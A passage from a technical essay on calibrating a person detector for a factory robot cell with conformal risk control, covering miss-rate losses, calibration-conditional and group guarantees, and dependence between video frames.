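The fraction of people without a matched box, which is one half in the example frame, is closest to the everyday meaning of a miss rate. This loss needs a rule for when a box matches a person. Most rules use intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0.

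Suppose the engineer lowers the confidence threshold to 0.1, so that the detector accepts the box around the hidden worker's head and shoulders. That box measures 60 by 60 pixels, while the labelled box around the whole body measures 60 by 180, so the IoU is one third. Aldirawi and colleagues required an IoU of 0.3 in their COCO experiment, so the worker would count as found. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* required 0.5, which would make the worker a miss at every confidence threshold. If the annotators had drawn the label around only the visible part of the body, the box would meet both requirements.

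A strict rule can count a miss even though the arm would have stopped, because the controller reacts to any accepted box in the zone. A loose rule can give credit for a box around somebody else. Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, accepted any overlap when calibrating a detector of lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Radiologists need only the rough location, and nodules are usually far enough apart that no box touches two of them. But workers often stand close together, so the box around one could easily touch a colleague behind. Aldirawi and colleagues' rule prevents this double credit by allowing each box to match only one object.

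The matched fraction is arguably too strict for a machine that only has to stop. In the example frame, the arm stops because there is a box around the first worker. An alarm loss is 0 whenever the image contains at least one accepted box, so it is 0 for this frame. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* bounds a loss of this kind, which is reasonable for a fire alarm because it only has to go off.

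In the cell, however, a box on the jacket would count the same as a box on a worker. If the jacket hung on the chair in every calibration image, every image would count as a successful detection, and the guarantee would be worthless once someone removed the jacket. The matched fraction avoids this problem and is never smaller than the alarm loss, since an image with people and no boxes scores 1 on both. A bound on the matched fraction therefore also bounds the rate at which occupied frames raise no alarm.

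If the robot adjusts its speed to the nearest person, as Kurzidem's group hopes, detecting one worker is not enough, because a missed worker may be closer to the arm. The engineer could then use a loss that is 1 whenever anyone in the image lacks a box and 0 otherwise. This loss is at least as large as the fraction of people without a matching box, so keeping its expected value under the same limit requires an equal or lower threshold.

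### Who counts as a person

Every loss compares the detector's output with labels, so the choice of what to label determines what can count as a miss. Hulsman and colleagues measured how much this matters in a public collection of 1,018 chest scans, each examined by four radiologists. Of the 2,669 nodules of three millimetres or more that at least one radiologist marked, all four agreed on only 928.

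Hulsman and colleagues took a detector trained on 601 of these scans and used the rest to build four test collections with different levels of agreement. For each collection, they calibrated on a random half of the scans, tested on the other half, and repeated this 10,000 times. The loss was the fraction of a scan's nodules that had no matched box, and the budget was 10%.

| Radiologists who marked the nodule | Scans | Found at a threshold of 0.5 | False alarms per scan | Found after calibration | False alarms per scan |
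|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 277 | 71% | 1.7 | 91% | 118.4 |
| At least 2 | 197 | 83% | 2.1 | 91% | 14.2 |
| At least 3 | 98 | 90% | 1.7 | 91% | 2.3 |
| All 4 | 83 | 91% | 2.0 | 91% | 2.8 |

The guarantee held at every level of agreement among radiologists, but the number of false alarms per scan varied from about 2 to 118. The detector was trained on nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, and it could find those marked by fewer only by returning very many boxes.

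People are easier to recognise than nodules, but annotators in a factory still have to decide whether an elbow behind a carton is a person. Public datasets can also contain odd labels. Andéol and colleagues found a COCO photograph in which a statue was labelled "person", and the detector's failure to find it counted as an error. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) leaves out every object that fills less than a thousandth of the image, which is sensible for an experiment but would exclude a distant person.

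The hardest case is a worker who is completely hidden from the camera. Annotators who see only that camera's image will not label the worker, so no loss function will count a miss. Labels based on a second camera with a different view would include the worker. These labels are better for a safety function, even though they raise the measured miss rate and no threshold can remove the added misses.

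### Empty frames

SeqCRC and the railway study both assign a loss of zero to images without objects. This makes little difference when nearly all the photographs contain an object. In the robot cell, as the previous section showed, empty frames lower the average loss, so the detector can miss more people and still meet the guarantee.

If a fraction p of the frames is occupied, a budget of alpha over all frames allows an average loss of alpha/p in the occupied ones. If people appear in 2% of the frames, one at a time, a budget of 1% allows the detector to miss the person in half of those frames, or 360 of the 720 in an hour of video at 10 frames per second. With a budget of 2%, a detector that never returned a box would stay within the budget.

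The engineer could compensate by tightening the budget over all frames to 0.02%, which would limit the miss rate among people to 1%. By the minimum size given earlier, that budget requires at least 4,999 calibration images, of which about 100 would be occupied. Calibrating on occupied images alone requires at least 99 for the same 1% limit, because the roughly 4,900 empty images provide no information about misses.

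The simpler solution is to leave out empty frames, as Luo and colleagues did with safe cases. Hulsman and colleagues used only scans with at least one nodule, and *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* discards images without a target object. Empty frames are still useful for measuring false alarms.

### Averaging over images or over people

Even among occupied frames, the average depends on whether each frame or each person gets equal weight. Hulsman and colleagues give an example in which a detector finds 9 of 10 nodules in one scan and 1 of 2 in another. The average per scan is 70%, while pooling all the nodules gives 10 of 12, or 83%. They chose the average per scan because pooling gives less weight to patients with few nodules, so a detector could do badly on those patients without the overall figure showing it.

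The average loss per image can also be lower than the share of people missed. Suppose 90 frames from the cell each show a lone worker, and 10 frames from the change of shift each show ten workers standing close together. If the detector finds every lone worker but only half of each group, the average loss per image is 5%, but the detector misses 50 of the 190 people, or 26%. Conformal risk control with the usual loss would accept this detector at a limit of just over 5%.

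For a robot that stops when it detects anybody, the average per image is arguably better, because finding five of ten people still stops the arm but missing a lone worker leaves it running. If the system must locate everyone, each person should count equally. But workers behind the same carton are likely to be missed together, so the engineer can't simply treat each person as a separate calibration example. As Andéol and colleagues point out, this would implicitly assume that people in the same image are independent.

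A different loss gives a bound per person without that assumption. The loss for an image is the number of people missed minus alpha times the number of people present, and the engineer applies the usual rule with a limit of zero. The loss can be negative, which the theorem allows as long as it has a maximum. If no image can contain more than K people, the rule selects the highest threshold for which

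people missed + (1 − alpha) × K ≤ alpha × people present,

where both counts are totals over the calibration images. The expected number of people missed in a new image is then at most alpha times the expected number present. With 1,000 labelled people, at most five in any image and a budget of 5%, the rule allows 45 misses. An empty frame adds nothing to either total, so it no longer matters how many there are. Only the images have to be exchangeable, not the individual people. As before, the rule needs a last setting that stops the arm whatever the detector returns, and each person for whom it stops must count as found.

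### People the network never proposes

The miss rate cannot fall below the share of people the detector misses even at the lowest possible threshold. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, this minimum is 11% to 18%, which includes objects with no box and objects whose boxes never reach the required IoU of 0.5.

Several settings outside the network's weights raise or lower this floor. Non-maximum suppression can delete the box around a worker who stands directly behind another. If the two boxes have an IoU of 0.6 and the limit is 0.5, the software treats the lower-scoring box as a duplicate and removes it before the threshold applies. Many detectors also cap the number of boxes they return, at 300 in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, and drop any box below a minimum score. In the railway study, the fixed threshold of 0.3 acted as a very high minimum score, which is why two detectors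 could not meet the budget however large the margin.

Hulsman and colleagues lowered the floor to almost zero. Their detector starts with up to 100,000 candidate boxes densely covering the scan, and any overlap counts as a match. Only two nodules had no matching box, and both had wrong coordinates in the records. But when boxes cover nearly the whole image, a match is weak evidence that the network recognised anything. In the robot cell, a threshold low enough to keep that many boxes would in effect stop the arm all the time.

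The engineer can measure the floor before choosing a budget by setting the threshold to its minimum and counting the labelled people who still have no matching box. If the budget is only slightly above the floor, the detector has to keep some of its lowest-scoring boxes, which produces many more false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image at a budget of 20%, depending on the conditions.

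The measured floor on the miss rate is reliable only if the calibration images were not selected with a detector. Andéol and colleagues selected their railway frames by running a pretrained detector over the videos with a low threshold, then labelled every visible signal by hand. A frame would have been left out if the detector had completely missed its only signal. If an engineer saved frames from the robot cell only when the detector responded, the calibration set would leave out the people it never finds, and the measured floor would be close to zero.

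## What the probability averages over

With a miss budget of 5%, conformal risk control guarantees that the probability of the detector missing the next person is at most 5%. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, this probability is taken over the random draw of both the n calibration images and the new one. If an engineer repeatedly collected a calibration set, computed a threshold and tested it on one new person, each time with fresh images, the detector would miss at most 5% of the new people over many rounds.

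No factory works like this. The engineer calibrates the cell once, and the arm may run on that threshold for years. What matters to the workers is the miss rate of that one threshold, and for each of them it also depends on posture and clothing. Three kinds of guarantee are possible:

- A marginal guarantee bounds the average over calibration sets and new images.
- A calibration-conditional guarantee bounds the miss rate of the threshold actually obtained, with a stated confidence such as 95%.
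- A group-conditional guarantee bounds the miss rate among people of one kind, for instance those who are crouching.

Conformal risk control gives the marginal guarantee. The other two need extra steps and more data.

### The miss rate of one threshold

In the earlier example with 999 images of one person each, the threshold was the 50th-lowest score. Everyone who could ever appear in the cell can be ranked by score, and each calibration person's position in that ranking is the fraction of people with lower scores. If the scores are continuous and the images are independent draws from one distribution, the 999 positions are independent random numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The detector misses everyone who scores below the 50th-lowest calibration person, so that person's position is the true miss rate of the threshold.

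The 50th-smallest of 999 such numbers follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution, which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. For any loss that is 0 or 1, the miss rate follows Beta(k, n+1−k), where k is alpha times (n+1), rounded down. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits this result to Vovk.

About 90% of calibrations with 999 images give a true miss rate between 3.9% and 6.2%. About 48% give a rate above 5%, 8% give a rate above 6%, and 0.4% give a rate above 7%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of the distribution, and that the distribution's tail determines how often an engineer gets a bad calibration.

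The miss rate varies much more when there are few images. With 19 images, the threshold is the lowest of their scores. The miss rate still averages 5%, but it exceeds 10% whenever none of the 19 people comes from the lowest-scoring tenth of the line. The probability of that is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. *A Gentle Introduction* recommends about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. With that many examples and an allowed error rate of 10%, the true error rate is typically between 8% and 12%.

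Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, ran an experiment of the same size on a spam filter, with 999 messages for calibration, 1,000 for testing and a 5% limit on errors. The measured error ranged from 4.1% to 7.7% over eight random splits. Part of this range comes from the test, because 1,000 messages give only an estimate of the true rate. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives a beta-binomial distribution that covers the variation from both calibration and testing. For these sample sizes, its standard deviation is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 0.69 for the true rate alone. An assessor who checks the cell with 1,000 new images and measures 6% therefore has little reason to suspect a calibration mistake.

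The marginal guarantee is more useful to a company that supplies many cells. If it installs 500 and calibrates each with its own 999 images, about 40 will have a true miss rate above 6%, but the average across all 500 will be close to 5%. If the company calibrates once and copies the threshold to every cell, an unlucky calibration will raise the miss rate in all of them.

### Why independence matters here

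The Beta calculation requires the images to be independent, not just exchangeable. Suppose the engineer shuffles a fixed collection of 1,000 images, calibrates on 999 and tests on the one left over. The 1,000 images are exchangeable, so the marginal guarantee holds. But the calibration set determines both the threshold and the remaining image, so the probability of a miss given that set is either 0 or 1.

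A marginal guarantee alone also allows far worse results than the Beta distribution does. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves this for full conformal prediction, an older variant that does not set aside calibration data. It constructs a score for which nearly 5% of data sets lead to an error on every new example, given a 5% error limit and plenty of data. The remaining data sets lead to hardly any errors, so the average is still 5%. This cannot happen with the split variant, which the robot cell uses, when the images are independent.

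Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, criticise the common claim that conformal guarantees hold for calibration sets of any size. They accept the theorem but argue that its usual reading assumes frequent recalibration with fresh data, which hospitals cannot do. In their test, a network classified microscope images of colon tissue into nine types, returning for each image a set of types meant to include the right one 90% of the time. With ten calibration images, 19% of calibrations produced sets that included the right type less than 85% of the time, close to the 20% that the Beta formula predicts. With 200 images, such large shortfalls disappeared.

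The criticism also applies to the robot cell, because its engineer calibrates only once. Kladny and colleagues add that calibration-conditional guarantees become informative only with very large calibration sets. This seems too pessimistic for a cell with a 5% budget where volunteers can supply a thousand independent examples, although much smaller budgets require far more data.

### Adding a confidence level

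The engineer can obtain a calibration-conditional guarantee by allowing fewer misses in the calibration set, and Vovk shows how many to allow. A threshold's true miss rate exceeds a level E only if the calibration set contains no more people from the lowest-scoring fraction E of the population than the number of misses allowed. The count of such people follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. If the rule allows 49 misses among 999 people, the true miss rate has a 48% chance of exceeding 5%. If it allows only 38, the chance falls to 4.4%, so the engineer can state with 95% confidence that this particular threshold misses at most 5% of people. The average miss rate over all calibrations would then be 3.9%.

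Vovk also gives a simpler formula, in which the true miss rate exceeds the budget by at most √(ln(1/delta)/(2n)), with confidence 1 − delta. For 999 images, a 5% budget and 95% confidence, its upper limit is 8.9%, compared with 6.2% from the binomial calculation, so the simpler formula is a poor basis for choosing a threshold.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to losses that can be fractions. The user sets alpha and delta, and the method keeps the expected loss of the chosen threshold at or below alpha with probability at least 1 − delta. For every threshold, it computes an upper confidence bound on the true average loss. It then selects the highest threshold at which this bound, and the bound at every lower threshold, is below alpha.

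When the loss is monotone, testing many thresholds does not make a mistake more likely. The true average loss equals alpha at some fixed threshold. The method can select a higher threshold only if the bound at the fixed one is too low, which happens with probability at most delta.

The confidence bound determines how cautious the method is. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, would allow 11 misses among the 999 people. Bates and colleagues present it as an illustration and recommend the exact binomial bound for losses of 0 or 1, which allows 38 misses. For fractional losses, they recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that is tighter when the losses vary little.

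Learn Then Test, the method of *Learn then Test* (2021), works even when the loss is not monotone. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) lists its steps:

1. For each candidate threshold, assume that its true average loss is at least alpha.
2. Compute the average loss on the calibration images and, from it, a p-value, which limits how probable so low an average would be under that assumption.
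3. Reject the assumption where the p-value is small enough, correcting for the number of candidates so that the probability of even one wrong rejection is at most delta.
4. Return all the thresholds for which the assumption was rejected.

The engineer may choose any of the returned thresholds, for instance the one with the fewest false alarms. The simplest correction for testing several candidates divides delta by their number. With 100 thresholds and a delta of 5%, each p-value must be at most 0.05%, which allows 28 misses among 999 people. For misses, it is better to start at the most cautious threshold, move upwards and stop at the first failure. This needs no correction and again allows 38 misses.

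| Rule for 999 people and a budget of 5% | Misses allowed in calibration |
|---|---|
| Conformal risk control, no confidence level | 49 |
| Exact binomial bound, 95% confidence | 38 |
| Learn Then Test, 100 thresholds, delta divided equally | 28 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, 95% confidence | 11 |

*Learn then Test* applies the method to an object detector and bounds several kinds of error at once. An engineer could use it to limit both misses and needless stops in the cell, though it may return no threshold if the detector cannot meet both limits.

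### The Bayesian alternative

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, derive a confidence level differently. They treat the true average loss as unknown and infer its plausible values from the calibration losses. At a given threshold, their method sorts the n losses and adds one loss of the maximum size B. It then draws n+1 random weights that sum to one, with every combination equally likely, and computes the weighted sum of the losses. Repeating the draw gives a distribution of possible average losses.

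Conformal risk control requires only the mean of this distribution to be at most alpha. Snell and Griffiths require 95% of the distribution to lie at or below alpha. For a loss of 0 or 1, the weighted sum follows a Beta distribution, and their requirement again allows 38 misses among 999 people. The Bayesian and binomial methods therefore select the same threshold in the simplest case, although the 95% means something different in each.

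Their main experiment used a task from Angelopoulos and colleagues, in which a network lists the kinds of object in COCO photographs and the loss is the share it misses. Each of 10,000 random splits had 1,000 calibration images and 3,952 test images. Conformal risk control exceeded the limit on the average loss in 43.76% of the splits, the Bayesian rule in 5.11%, and the method of Bates and colleagues in none. The three methods' lists averaged 2.93, 3.04 and 3.57 entries, respectively.

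With the Bayesian rule, the extra confidence therefore made the lists about 4% longer. The comparison is unfair to Bates and colleagues, however, because Snell and Griffiths used their method with a Hoeffding bound instead of the tighter bound that Bates and colleagues recommend for fractional losses. The Bayesian rule also assumes that the maximum loss is known and that the images are independent and come from the same distribution as those met in use, so it has no special protection against a change in the factory.

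### Choosing a threshold and measuring a fixed system

Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that researchers have misused Vovk's guarantee to certify systems that are already fixed. They criticise three 2024 papers on learned controllers and autonomous systems, by Lin and Bansal, Chilakamarri and colleagues, and Vincent and colleagues. In each paper, the researchers want to know how often a given system fails. Vovk's theorem instead bounds how often a set of predicted outcomes contains the next outcome, and that set can change with the calibration data.

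The example has only two recorded runs, each either safe or unsafe. With the example's settings, the conformal method predicts "safe or unsafe" if both runs were unsafe, and "safe" otherwise. For any level E chosen in advance, the theorem guarantees with confidence E² that the prediction is right with probability at least 1 − E. If E is 80%, the guarantee holds with 64% confidence, and the prediction must be right with probability at least 20%.

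Suppose the system fails in 90% of runs. Both recorded runs are unsafe with probability 81%, and the method then predicts "safe or unsafe", which is always right but uninformative. In the other 19% of cases it predicts "safe", which is right only 10% of the time. The theorem holds because 81% is more than 64%, but only because the uninformative prediction is so common. An engineer who saw "safe" and concluded that the system fails in at most 80% of runs would be wrong every time.

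Coppola and Mazo conclude that the method cannot give a valid confidence interval for the failure rate, and they recommend older statistical tools such as the Clopper-Pearson interval of 1934. Their warning is useful, but the example does not quite support this conclusion. If the engineer reports "at most 80%" after the prediction "safe" and "no limit" after "safe or unsafe", the report is correct with probability at least 64% whatever the failure rate, which is all a 64% confidence bound requires. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound also gives 80% after one failure in two runs. It is still the better tool, because it gives 40% after two safe runs, while the conformal report stays at 80%.

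The objection matters less when the engineer uses the data to set a threshold, as in the cell. The guarantee then applies to whichever threshold the rule selects. If the calibration goes badly, the rule lowers the threshold, in the extreme case until the arm always stops. Always stopping corresponds to the uninformative prediction in the two-run example, but here it protects people, and the lost production is easy to notice. Vovk describes a similar use, a spam filter whose threshold depends only on the scores of legitimate messages. The share of those messages it blocks has both a marginal and a calibration-conditional limit.

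Coppola and Mazo's warning does apply if the supplier delivers the detector with a fixed threshold of 0.5 and the engineer only wants to certify it. The engineer should then count the misses on new labelled images and compute a binomial bound on the miss rate. With 49 misses among 999 people, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 6.2%.

It also applies if the engineer rejects unwanted results, for example by collecting another calibration set when the threshold gives too many false alarms. With five sets of 999 people and the rule that allows 38 misses, the probability that the highest of the five thresholds misses more than 5% of people is about 20%, compared with 4.4% for a single set. An assessor would need to know how many calibrations the engineer ran.

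### The crouching worker

A confidence level accounts for the chance of an unlucky calibration set, but the guaranteed miss rate is still an average over everyone who enters the cell. Suppose 50 of the 999 people in the calibration images are crouching, the rest are upright, and every crouching person scores lower than every upright one. The rule that allows 49 misses then sets the threshold at the 50th-lowest score. The detector finds all the upright people but misses 49 of the 50 who are crouching, a miss rate of 98% for that group, even though the calibration meets the 5% limit exactly.

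The same could happen to people in fire protection suits. A worker who wears one on every shift always faces the miss rate for people in suits, however well the detector does with other workers. Vovk gives the example of a method with a 5% error limit that errs for 10% of men and no women, and remarks that both groups could object to the 5% figure. *A Gentle Introduction* recommends reporting the result for the worst group alongside the average.

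Vovk proves that no useful method can give the stronger guarantee, one that holds for every possible image, without further assumptions about the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a short proof. For any image, even one that seems to show an empty floor, the calibration set almost certainly doesn't contain the same combination of pixels. The calibration data therefore cannot rule out a distribution in which this image occurs very rarely, but always with a hidden person in it. A method that guarantees a miss rate of at most 5% for every image, under every distribution, must then stop the arm with a probability of at least 95% when it receives this image. The same argument applies to every other image, so the arm would hardly ever run.

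An engineer can get a guarantee for each of a limited number of groups by dividing the calibration images into those groups and calculating a threshold for each. Exchangeability is enough for the marginal version of this guarantee. In Vovk's spam experiment, a single calibration with a 5% limit gave average error rates of 3.6% on legitimate messages and 9.1% on spam. When the two classes were calibrated separately, both rates were just over 5%.

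Separate thresholds are practical only if the controller can determine which group applies. It can use the time of day, the camera or perhaps the weather, but not whether a person is crouching, because the detector has to find the person first. For posture and clothing, the engineer can calculate a threshold for each group and use the lowest one for everybody. This keeps every group's miss rate within the budget, but the whole cell then has the false-alarm rate that comes with the hardest group's threshold.

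Each group also needs enough examples. With 50 crouching people and a budget of 5%, the marginal rule allows one miss. The true miss rate for crouching people then averages 3.9%, but has a 28% chance of exceeding 5%. To be 95% confident that it is at most 5%, at least 59 people are needed, even if the detector misses none. Vovk suggests avoiding groups with fewer than about 100 examples.

Four postures, three kinds of clothing and three degrees of concealment make 36 groups, which at 59 people each would require 2,124 people and a detector that misses none of them. The engineer will probably have to merge groups, and the limit for a merged group again applies only to its average miss rate. A worker lying on the floor in a fire suit might share a group with people crouching in ordinary overalls, and could have a much higher miss rate than they do.

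## Exchangeability and the dependence between video frames

Every guarantee described so far, including those for separate groups, requires exchangeability. Shafer and Vovk call a sequence of variables exchangeable if any reordering leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. In their illustration, one person writes each observed value on a tile and shakes the tiles in a bag, so that a second person can see the values but not the order in which they occurred. If the sequence is exchangeable, every order of the tiles is equally likely. For the robot cell, the bag holds 999 calibration images and one image from service. If these are exchangeable, someone who inspects all 1,000 has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking out the new one.

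Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, and many papers assume this stronger condition, as Andéol and colleagues do for their photographs. But exchangeable variables can depend on each other. Suppose someone picks at random between two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and tosses the chosen coin twice. Shafer and Vovk give the probabilities as 0.41 for two heads, 0.41 for two tails, and 0.09 for each of the mixed results. The tosses are exchangeable because the two mixed orders are equally probable. They are not independent, because the second toss has a 50% chance of heads overall but an 82% chance after a first head.

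Exchangeable variables all have the same distribution, but the converse is false. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and writes the result down twice, then tosses again and writes that result down once. Each of the three entries has a 50% chance of being heads, but the sequence heads, heads, tails has a probability of 1 in 4, while heads, tails, heads is impossible. Consecutive video frames resemble the first two entries in that the second largely repeats the first.

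*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which data collected over time can break exchangeability. One is distribution shift, for instance when the company issues new overalls. The other is dependence in time, which can undermine the guarantee even if conditions in the hall never change. The paper also distinguishes grouped data, such as several measurements from each patient, where the groups are independent of one another. Factory video has features of both grouped data and time series. Its frames fall into encounters, each a person's continuous presence in the monitored zone, and the frames within each encounter are ordered.

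### Near-copies on both sides of a split

A walking person looks almost the same from one frame to the next, a person kneeling to adjust the gripper may hardly move for a minute, and the background stays the same throughout. Fixed wildlife cameras have the same problem. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a project that trained species classifiers for such cameras, reports that one animal typically triggers a burst of near-identical frames, so it keeps related images together when dividing them into training and test sets. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) describes the same leakage risk when consecutive frames of a driving video end up in different sets.

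*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of photographs of data-centre hardware, measured how common such near-copies can be. It grouped images whose 64-bit fingerprints differed from that of a central image in at most 6 bits. After a random split, 75% of the test images had a near-copy in the training set, but none did when whole groups stayed together. The share could well be higher in video. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) concludes that most visual datasets have some leakage of this kind, either within the dataset or from another one.

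These studies are about training and test images, but near-copies also distort a comparison between calibration and test frames. Suppose the engineer records 20 encounters of 500 frames each, with one person in view, and shuffles the 10,000 frames into two equal halves. In an extreme case, each person's score is constant throughout the encounter and no two people have the same score. With a budget of 7%, conformal risk control allows 349 misses among the 5,000 calibration frames. The lowest-scoring person appears in about 250 of them, and the two lowest-scoring people together appear in about 500. The rule therefore sets the threshold at the second-lowest person's score, and the detector misses the lowest-scoring person in every frame.

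In the test half, the detector misses the same person again, in about 5% of the frames. Repeated random splits give nearly the same result, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. These results make the detector seem safely within its budget, but it will miss any new visitor who scores below the second-lowest of the 20 people, which has a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%, if the encounters are exchangeable. If the people are independent draws, the true miss rate varies from one set of 20 to another with a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points, nearly thirty times that of the random splits.

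The theorem still holds for the shuffled frames, because shuffling makes them exchangeable. However, its guarantee covers only the miss rate on another frame from the same 20 encounters, which is of no use once those people have left. The rule's correction for the new image is also far too small, because it treats the next visitor as one more frame after 5,000 rather than one more encounter after 20.

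### What 10,000 frames are worth

Real scores vary within an encounter, so the frames contain somewhat more information than 20 independent images. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect. If each group has m members and the average correlation between two members of a group is ρ, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

The total number of frames divided by the design effect is the number of independent frames that would give an equally precise estimate of the average loss. With 500 frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 250.5, so the 10,000 frames are equivalent to about 40 independent ones.

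| Correlation between losses in one encounter | 10,000 frames from 20 encounters are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 independent frames |
| 0.01 | 1,669 |
| 0.1 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 |

With a correlation of 0.5 and an overall miss rate of 5%, a detector that misses a person in one frame has a 52.5% chance of missing the same person in another frame of that encounter. If the 10,000 frames were independent, the standard error of the miss rate would be 0.2 percentage points, but here it is 3.4. Recording at 100 frames per second would not reduce this error, because the resulting 100,000 frames would still be worth about 40 independent ones.

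The 3,414 railway frames mentioned earlier, from 41 journeys, would be equivalent to about 81 independent frames if each journey contributed the same number and the correlation were also 0.5.

The engineer can't use 40 as the sample size in the conformal rule, however. The design effect describes the precision of an average, while the conformal guarantee depends on where a new case could rank among the old ones. With a sample size of 40, the rule would accept budgets as low as 1/41, or 2.4%. But workers whom the detector misses in every frame could make up 4% of visitors, and a recording of 20 visitors could easily include none of them. Without further assumptions, a guarantee about the next visitor must use the number of encounters as the sample size.

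### Calibrating on encounters

The simplest remedy is to draw one frame at random from each encounter. If the encounters are exchangeable, the 20 selected frames are exchangeable with a frame drawn in the same way from a new encounter, so the ordinary theorem applies. *CAPTURE* (2026), a method for finding the passage in a video that matches a query, similarly treats each video as an independent unit and draws one query from it, so it allows errors within a video to be related. The disadvantages for the robot cell are that the engineer discards 9,980 labelled frames and that the threshold depends on which frames are drawn.

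Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, show how to use all the frames. They assume "hierarchical exchangeability", meaning that the groups are exchangeable with each other and so are the observations within each group. Their example is a study of pupils from several classrooms. Pupils in the same classroom resemble each other, so treating all the pupils as one exchangeable sample can invalidate the guarantee for a pupil from a new classroom.

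Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, gives every group the same total weight, however many observations it contains, and adds one imaginary group with the worst possible score. For the cell, the engineer averages the loss over the frames of each encounter and then applies conformal risk control to those averages. With K encounters and a loss between 0 and 1, the rule selects the highest threshold for which

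(sum of the K encounter averages + 1) / (K + 1) ≤ alpha.

With 20 encounters and a budget of 7%, the averages may add up to at most 0.47. In the earlier example with constant scores, the detector must therefore detect all 20 people. The threshold drops to the lowest of their scores, and the probability of missing a new visitor falls from 9.5% to 4.8%.

Lee and colleagues compared several methods in a simulation with a 20% error limit. With 50 calibration groups of five observations, their method, which uses every observation, had an average error rate of 18.7%, and drawing one observation per group gave 19.5%. Their published standard errors imply that the error rate was much steadier with every observation: it varied between trials by about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 5.6 with one observation per group. With only ten calibration groups of two, their method had an error rate of 14.5%,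 but a version without the imaginary worst group exceeded the limit at 23.4%.

In their original order, video frames don't satisfy the second half of hierarchical exchangeability, because the first frame of an encounter often shows someone only partly in view. The calculation ignores that order, so the guarantee applies to a frame drawn at random from the new encounter. The miss rate in the first few frames could be much higher, and those frames matter most for stopping the arm in time. An engineer can instead define a different loss for the whole encounter, such as one that penalises long runs of misses.

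Weighting encounters equally also changes what the average measures. A half-hour repair produces 18,000 frames, and a five-second walk through the zone produces 50. The repair counts 360 times as much as the walk in a pooled average, but the same in an average over encounters. A budget of 1% now requires at least 99 encounters, however long each one lasts.

Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, warn that exchangeability typically fails when the calibration set is a single video, because its frames are correlated. They suggest avoiding near-copies when collecting the data. They tested on 1,214 images of objects on a table. The people who took the pictures had divided the possible viewpoints into equal pieces and kept at most one image from each. With 200 calibration images and a 10% error limit, the computed regions contained the object's true position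 and orientation in about 90% of the images. However, the 200 calibration images were also among the 1,214 test images, which weakens this evidence.

The engineer could divide the floor of the cell into squares and take one image of a person standing in each. That would remove most near-copies, but the guarantee would then apply to a person who is equally likely to stand in any square. Real workers probably keep to a few paths. If the same volunteer posed for every image, the calibration set would still contain only one person.

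### Dependence that fades with time

Other theoretical work keeps the ordinary method and calculates how much the guarantee weakens. *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the data are stationary, meaning that all stretches of the sequence of equal length have the same distribution, and that distant parts of the sequence are nearly independent. A coefficient β(a) measures the dependence between everything up to a given time and everything at least a steps later, and it must shrink to zero as a grows.

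Under these assumptions, split conformal prediction has an error rate of at most alpha plus a penalty, which is small when the calibration sequence is long compared with the time over which dependence fades. If the dependence fades fast enough, the penalty shrinks at the same rate as the corresponding term for independent data. Oliveira and colleagues report that dependence had a relatively small effect in their experiments. They also sketch an extension to the method of Bates and colleagues, which adds a confidence level.

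However, this bound is useless for the 20 encounters. Suppose frames are strongly dependent up to 500 frames apart and independent beyond that. The proof divides the recording into pairs of blocks, and each block must be at least 500 frames long, so 10,000 frames provide at most ten pairs. The penalty then exceeds 20 percentage points, far more than the budget.

Stocker and colleagues extend this analysis and conclude that the loss of validity is very mild for stationary, weakly dependent data, and that distribution shift is the larger problem. This is plausible for a recording with thousands of encounters, but not for one afternoon with 20. The conclusion also holds only on average. In one of their examples, a temperature forecast calibrated during mild weather fails just after a sudden heat spike, when another hot day is likely. Similarly, if the detector has just missed a crouching worker,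 the chance that it misses again in the next frame is far above 5%.

### One new frame at a time

Dependence among the frames a detector processes in deployment does less harm than dependence in the calibration set. Luo and colleagues point out that the conformal proof compares the calibration examples with a single new example. Each new example, taken alone, must therefore be exchangeable with the calibration set, but the new examples may depend on each other in any way. They call this condition marginal exchangeability. In their driving application, each calibration example comes from a different scene, while the test examples may all come from one new scene. Each test example, taken alone, is still a random excerpt from a random scene, like the calibration examples.

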